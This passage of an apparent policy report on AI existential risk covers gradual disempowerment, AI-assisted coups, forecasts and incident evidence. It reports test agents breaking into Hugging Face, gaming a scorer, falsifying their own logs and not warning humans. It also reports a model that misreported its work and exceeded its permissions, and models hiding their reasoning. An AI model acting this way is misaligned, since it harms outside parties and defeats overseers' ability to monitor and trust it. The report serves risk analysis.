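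An emergency power can only help in the early stages, by cutting off a system's access or stopping the harm from spreading. Permanent disempowerment can happen without a catastrophe, so it may never involve these early stages.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen even if no AI system ever sought power. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people influence them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. It gives more weight to a less visible cause, which is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaced that work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

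About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. Businesses produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI might eventually do nearly all of them. A firm that insisted on human oversight would then lose business to one that did not. People would earn less in wages, so companies would have less reason to produce what people need.

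States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who mistreat people too badly risk a revolt, or security forces that refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can give its citizens less attention. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and might stop protests before they grew.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, harmful ideas could outlast the people they harmed.

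Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can simply move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the state for their living and the state would no longer rely on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby for lighter rules and influence public opinion. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked, so solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent it.

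The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. According to the paper, absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

The case for relative disempowerment is much stronger. Oil states offer real evidence that governments become less accountable when they do not need their citizens' taxes. But people still run those states, and the rulers share wealth to keep important groups loyal, so oil states are poor evidence that a society would let its members starve or could never change course.

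Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting the process early by tracking labour's share of output, the share produced by AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. These figures could show a trend, but they do not identify when the loss becomes permanent.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Slow harm could also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" account, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In the second account, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

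Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout has a clear date, but societies could have survived it without the damage of the previous years.

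One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that societies are now far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. The scenario therefore needs a separate reason why people could not rebuild, and the wars it ends with may be a better reason than the blackout.

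The distinction is still useful to regulators. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would watch particular sectors and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. An authority that monitored only the most powerful models could miss a build-up of failures in ordinary ones.

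### Whether institutions would correct course

Both slow accounts assume that people would fail to stop a process they could see happening. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this unrealistic. Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe many ways one harm makes another worse, but few ways harm provokes resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

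Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. These differences are reasons to doubt the "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If one large society kept people in charge, others would see that it was possible.

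But resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power. A country that held out might also fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength and come under pressure to give in.

People still have economic and political power, and the objection is convincing if they use it before AI replaces most of their work. It is less convincing if the early stages are comfortable, as relative disempowerment might be, and people object only once they have little bargaining power left. Institutions could plausibly fail to correct course, but nobody has shown that they could never correct it later.

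### Misuse and seizure of power

People could also use AI to cause these outcomes deliberately, with systems that work as intended. A person who wanted to kill everyone would already have the objective, the first of RAND's four requirements, and would need AI only for help with the other three. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction as an intentional, human-caused risk with a fairly direct path to harm. The intent and the direct path make this risk easier to define in law than a slow process with thousands of contributors.

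Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring how much AI helps by comparing people who use it with similar people who have only conventional tools. They warn that better answers to scientific questions do not prove that someone would succeed in a laboratory. Even a very deadly attack would face the obstacles that RAND found to killing the last survivors.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers war the greatest danger from the misuse of advanced AI. States have far more resources than terrorists, and new technologies have often proved destructive in war. Automated systems could also escalate an unwanted crisis by leaving leaders less time to check whether a warning is real.

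A small group might instead use AI to take power and keep it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are the most likely to try, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the government or armed forces later use. A few officials could also reserve for themselves the systems most capable of planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

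Most dictatorships eventually end, but one that relied on AI might be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can change sides. A ruler whose AI systems did this work would not face that danger. This argument is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, except that here somebody chooses to make other people unnecessary. It shows that such a regime could last unusually long, but not that it would never fall.

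Davidson and colleagues propose audits for hidden loyalties, rules against misuse within AI projects, and wider access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They include heads of state among the likely culprits, which makes emergency powers awkward to draft because a head of state would often hold them.

### Comparing the routes

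The table compares the routes on points that matter to an emergency clause. The reversal column is the least certain because no society has yet reached the end of any of these routes.

| Route | Is there a datable event? | Who causes it? | Can people reverse it? | What warning might there be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned AI system | Yes, though the system might hide the beginning | The system, after its developers fail to control it | Perhaps while the loss of control is bounded, but not once it is complete | Dangerous abilities combined with wide access; the system may conceal its goals |
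| Mass killing with AI's help | Yes, the attack | A person, group or state | Not the deaths, but survivors may be able to rebuild | Signs of preparation, if anyone is looking for them |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Usually, though the preparations may look lawful | Heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects | More easily before AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse orders | A few people with exclusive access to the strongest systems; hidden loyalties that an audit might find |
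| Accumulative collapse | Yes for the final trigger, but not for the build-up | Many people and organisations, often with no shared plan | Probably for each disruption, but less clearly for the final collapse | Repeated failures that spread between sectors |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Companies, governments and individuals following ordinary incentives | Yes at first, with growing difficulty | A falling share of income from work; more decisions and spending by AI without supervision |

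## Judging the evidence from tests and incidents

Takeover by a misaligned AI system is easier to study in advance than the other routes to an existential outcome, because researchers can watch how AI systems behave when they could gain by breaking the rules. Researchers cannot test whether a takeover would succeed or last, but tests and incidents can support or weaken the argument's earlier claims that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, gather access as a means to those goals, and do so before anyone notices.

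Most of the evidence since the 2026 International AI Safety Report is about long-term planning and concealment, two of the abilities that would have to improve before AI systems could cause humanity to lose control.

### What tests can show

Developers and outside evaluators usually test a model by giving it a task in a closed computer environment and recording what it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according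 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The problem therefore extends beyond one company. But a count of nineteen actions doesn't show how often they happen. Nineteen in a hundred test runs would be alarming, while nineteen in a million would be much less so.

Critics also object that such tests are contrived. If testers remove a model's safeguards and give it a task it cannot complete honestly, they may cause the misbehaviour they report. OpenAI's own figures, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly support this objection. They come from a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure while working on hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

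Tests of how a product will treat its users should therefore use the version the company sells. But a hundredfold reduction is not always enough. A model that misbehaved once in every thousand tasks would, after that reduction, still misbehave ten times in every million. Developers also run models in their own labs without the safeguards they give customers, and in July 2026 one such test caused real harm.

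### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

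OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of these joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

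Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI concluded that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

This was specification gaming on a very large scale. The agents pursued a passing score, the objective the test had given them, and collected passwords and access along the way. This is good evidence that access is useful even for a dull goal, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting goals of their own. But some behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some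 helped the group when it did not benefit their own task.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a human. Developers who want AI systems to monitor each other cannot assume that one will report another.

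Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, although every case they found was a small and obvious trial. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But the investigators relied mainly on the transcripts for evidence, so a more skilful attempt could have misled them too.

#### The harm and the delay

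OpenAI says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. On Apollo Research's scale, this was a deviation because it was serious for the companies involved but far below a national event.

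OpenAI's slow response is more worrying than the damage. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and let testing resume without understanding what the messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

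This strongly supports the claim that developers may not notice a problem in time, especially as the agents made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI replies that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so this is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

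The incident does not show that control was impossible to regain. Many agents stopped abruptly on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI began stopping its remaining test runs on July 19. OpenAI arguably lost control for more than a week under the EU's definition, but it did not under the International AI Safety Report's stricter one, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

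#### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The agreement covered seven questions, but not whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not question the main model involved. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models worth roughly $400,000.

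They needed that access because there was too much material for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It often took the point of view of the agents it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

After *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that it should not be called independent, because the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The complaint about the arrangement is fair, but it casts little doubt on the central facts. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate an attack that embarrassed it, and Hugging Face published its own technical account. The explanation of the agents' motives is less certain, because it relies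 on their written reasoning and on another AI system's reading of it.

#### How close it came to a takeover

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compares the attack with the simpler cheating known six months earlier and says it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra fears that agents could next set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and recruit newer models to it. If the company handed over more and more of its work, the agents might end up controlling it. Cotra thinks leading systems will probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

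The incident makes the start of this scenario more believable. Agents cooperated for days and passed work on to others, so a project could continue after one agent stopped. But the later stages require agents to keep a shared goal for much longer, hide it from people looking for them, and overcome resistance from outside the company. Nobody has observed any of these later stages, so the 50 per cent figure is better read as a measure of Cotra's surprise than as an estimate of how much of the scenario remains.

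### Decisions and doubts inside the laboratories

OpenAI scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

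The decision is more persuasive than a company's general warnings about AI, because cancelling a product is costly. But it shows only that the model failed OpenAI's standard. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its permissions is unfit for many jobs, but it may be far from able to threaten humanity. The case also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect developers to catch bad behaviour before they give a system an important role. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

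Companies also withhold models from release for ordinary reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but explained that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell. An official should therefore not treat the lack of a release as a sign of danger. Nor should an official treat it as a sign of safety, since the public could not use the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

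*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

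These sources are closer to the models than almost anyone else, and there are too many of them to dismiss the report as the complaint of one unhappy employee. But they are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Many employees" could also be a small share of the staff. Without the test records, outsiders can't tell whether "difficult to control" describes a model that ignores instructions or one that escapes its test environment. The report gives a regulator good reason to demand those records, but it is a weak basis for ordering a model shut down.

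The sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story". The Hugging Face investigators learned about the agents' motives by reading what the agents wrote. If future models do not write down their real reasons, a similar investigation could establish what the models did but not why.

### Where AI still falls short

Other evidence suggests that the most alarming forecasts are premature. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The human technique, which the models had not seen, taught an AI system to learn from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that their best result achieved only 15 per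 cent of the human technique's improvement, and that their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

Two further studies support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. In November, Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

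These results weaken the case for an imminent intelligence explosion, but they are less reassuring about loss of control. GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved the 15 per cent result, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Breaking into a company evidently does not require the ability to make original discoveries, and hundreds of agents working together can do things that a single agent cannot.

The results may also date quickly. Epoch AI's research test used a single human technique and could not include the stronger models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A regulator who relied on the previous year's low score could be badly wrong.

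### A ladder of evidence

Officials need a way to compare a failed test with an attack on a real company. The ladder below ranks evidence by what an AI system is confirmed to have done, not by how much harm it could do.

| Level | What someone has confirmed | Example from 2026 | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Worrying test result | A model deceives people or exceeds its permissions in a test | GPT-6.1 Astra | How often it happens, and whether normal safeguards prevent it |
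| 2. Repeated result | Outside testers find the same behaviour, even with normal safeguards in place | Partial: the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions by two companies' models | What the system can reach, and who is about to give it more access |
| 3. Unauthorised action inside the developer | A system breaks its limits on the developer's working computers | OpenAI's agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May | Whether the developer understands the cause, and whether outsiders are at risk |
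| 4. Unauthorised action against outsiders | A system breaks into or damages something that belongs to someone else, but its operators can still stop it | The attack on Hugging Face | Whether the operators have found every running copy and every stolen password |
| 5. Uncontrolled action | A system continues to act after its operators have discovered it and tried to stop it | None of the cases above | Whether anyone can still contain it, and how far the harm could spread |

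Even reaching the fifth level would not prove that a system is an existential threat. A weak program that spread from computer to computer could reach that level and be only a nuisance, while a much more capable system at the first level could be more dangerous. Officials therefore have to consider the system's abilities and access as well as its level. Anonymous warnings from staff do not belong on any level until someone has checked them, but officials can use them to decide where to look.

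A system can skip levels of the ladder, and the people monitoring it may find out late. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on May 12 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. It took OpenAI another nine days to discover that the attackers were its own agents. An official who hears only about confirmed attacks on outsiders would have learned of the problem after the two months in which stopping the tests could have prevented the attack.

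## Putting a probability on the risk

Every probability of existential catastrophe from AI rests on someone's judgment, because there are no past AI takeovers to count in the way an insurer counts house fires. Researchers have produced such figures by multiplying estimates for the steps of an argument, surveying experts, or running forecasting tournaments. Some now want to borrow methods from insurers, who sometimes have to price disasters that have never happened.

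### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six steps that would have to happen by 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outdo the best people at work that brings power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
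| 2. Developers have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
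| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith published this estimate of about 5 per cent in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the individual steps.

Carlsmith supports some of these figures better than others. His 80 per cent allows for the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do most of the work instead. He puts step four at 65 per cent because he expects smaller failures to come first and thinks people may respond to them. Companies and governments would try hard to avoid a trillion-dollar loss, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He bases the figure in step one on his own and other people's forecasts of AI progress, without arguing for it, and admits that he had not thought very much about step six.

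Modest disagreements about the steps make a large difference to the result. Raising steps three, four and five by ten percentage points each, to 50, 75 and 50 per cent, brings the total to 9.3 per cent. Lowering them by ten points each instead gives 2.4 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent, partly "depending on my mood".

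Progress since 2021 matters too. Someone who now considered the first two steps certain, and changed nothing else, would get 9.9 per cent.

Some critics think that this method understates the risk. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 per cent, so a longer list of steps produces a lower total. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give only 11 per cent. People also find it hard to judge a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would know that developers had failed to control them, and might well give step five more than 40 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his total is a lower bound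 for catastrophes of this kind, and would add a percentage point or two.

He also tried a version with only three steps, which gives about the same answer (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6 per cent). This is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version's result.

Other critics object that multiplying guesses makes them look like measurements. Carlsmith concedes much of this. He thinks the steps are too vague for a prediction market and that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He also acknowledges that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. Correcting the total upwards for the multiple stage fallacy would not answer this objection, because the corrected figure would still be a guess.

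The list of steps is more useful than the overall probability, because two people who arrive at 1 per cent and 20 per cent can find the step on which they disagree and look for evidence about it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and reviews the evidence for them.

### Asking experts

Another method is to ask many people for the final figure. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023, they asked some of these researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this wording had a median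 of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high figures, so lobbyists on each side can accurately cite a different average.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion would bring people's views closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at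 1 per cent. The gap between the two groups was wider for AI alone.

More recent figures come from two sources. The first is Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Metaculus's estimates as of March 2026. The second is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

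| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
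| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | About 3% |
| LEAP's AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The last row measures catastrophic risk, not existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe of that size a 12 per cent chance, four times their figure for extinction. But neither the tournament nor the LEAP question counted a future in which everyone survived but lost control.

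Specialists confuse these categories too. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction, but Ord was estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, a broader category. A drafter who copied the figure into a law about extinction would overstate how likely Ord thought extinction was.

The most informative result from the Forecasting Research Institute compares the same forecasters' answers to the same question under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The experts' estimate for 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and their estimate for 2030 rose from 0.08 per cent to 1 per cent. Worried and unworried forecasters agreed that the reason was that governments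 and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of the world's population.

Superforecasters give low probabilities for extinction, but both they and the experts think smaller AI disasters are fairly likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

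### Asking the public

In September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. About half thought AI company leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

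Other polls produced quite different percentages. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

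Opinion may have shifted over the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, but the pollsters also asked about different things. A person can be concerned about a danger, or call it a moderate risk, without thinking it likely.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll might have picked a milder option if the poll had offered one.

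*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites the Politico poll in discussing proposals for AI "kill switches", and finds it dangerously unclear when using one would be justified. Polls can show that voters would support a kill-switch law, but they cannot help decide when to use the switch.

### Why the answers differ so much

Experts are sensitive to wording too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts were for even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Researchers have shifted the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction even further, from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, by changing how they asked for the number.

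Professional forecasters can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how it presented a question that involved predicting other people's judgments.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, but also to small changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. A February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in work on existential risk found a median of 25 per cent, but people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work in that field.

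Excluding everyone with a special interest would not produce a neutral sample either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Their lower estimates could reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments, but people who find the arguments unconvincing may also stop reading about them.

Skill at building AI also does not guarantee skill at predicting it. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to reach an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, but AI systems were solving famous ones three years later. This error concerns the speed of progress and does not show that the researchers underestimated the danger. But if LEAP's experts are right that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, a risk estimate that assumed slow progress is probably too low.

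Discussion did not correct these problems. Few people in the 2022 tournament changed their views much, although they had months to persuade one another. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent.

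By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Neither group's record therefore gave it more authority. The questions covered topics such as renewable energy and AI test scores, so the results were only an indirect guide to anyone's judgment about extinction. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, either.

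The two sides probably also start from different assumptions. A sceptic may point out that humanity has survived every danger so far and ask for strong evidence that this one is different. A worried person may reply that nobody has ever built something more capable than people, so past survival is little comfort. New evidence often fits both views. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, agents broke out of a test, and people stopped them.

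### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem: analysts cannot give a probability to a disaster they have not imagined. It takes its model from US terrorism insurance. The federal programme that supports this insurance has required insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets an insurer check which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

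Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what might have prevented them. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. Repeating the process gradually identifies disasters that no one had imagined. The two teams should work independently, which is sensible because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it too plausible. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to reduce overreaction as well as complacency, since underwriters would give far-fetched stories low probabilities.

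The simplest version of the mathematics adds up the losses from all the disasters in a period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters in t years, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. Suppose a certain kind of AI disaster happened once every 50 years on average and each cost $200 billion. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters would be 0.2 and the expected loss $40 billion. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent.

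A government could use a figure like this to decide how much insurance AI companies should carry. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked to estimate only the losses if the bomb went off. For AI, the probability of a disaster is harder to estimate than the losses. The equation also assumes that disasters can happen repeatedly and that their losses can be measured in money. Extinction can happen only once, and no sum of money would compensate for it. The method therefore suits bounded loss of control and other recoverable catastrophes much better than existential ones.

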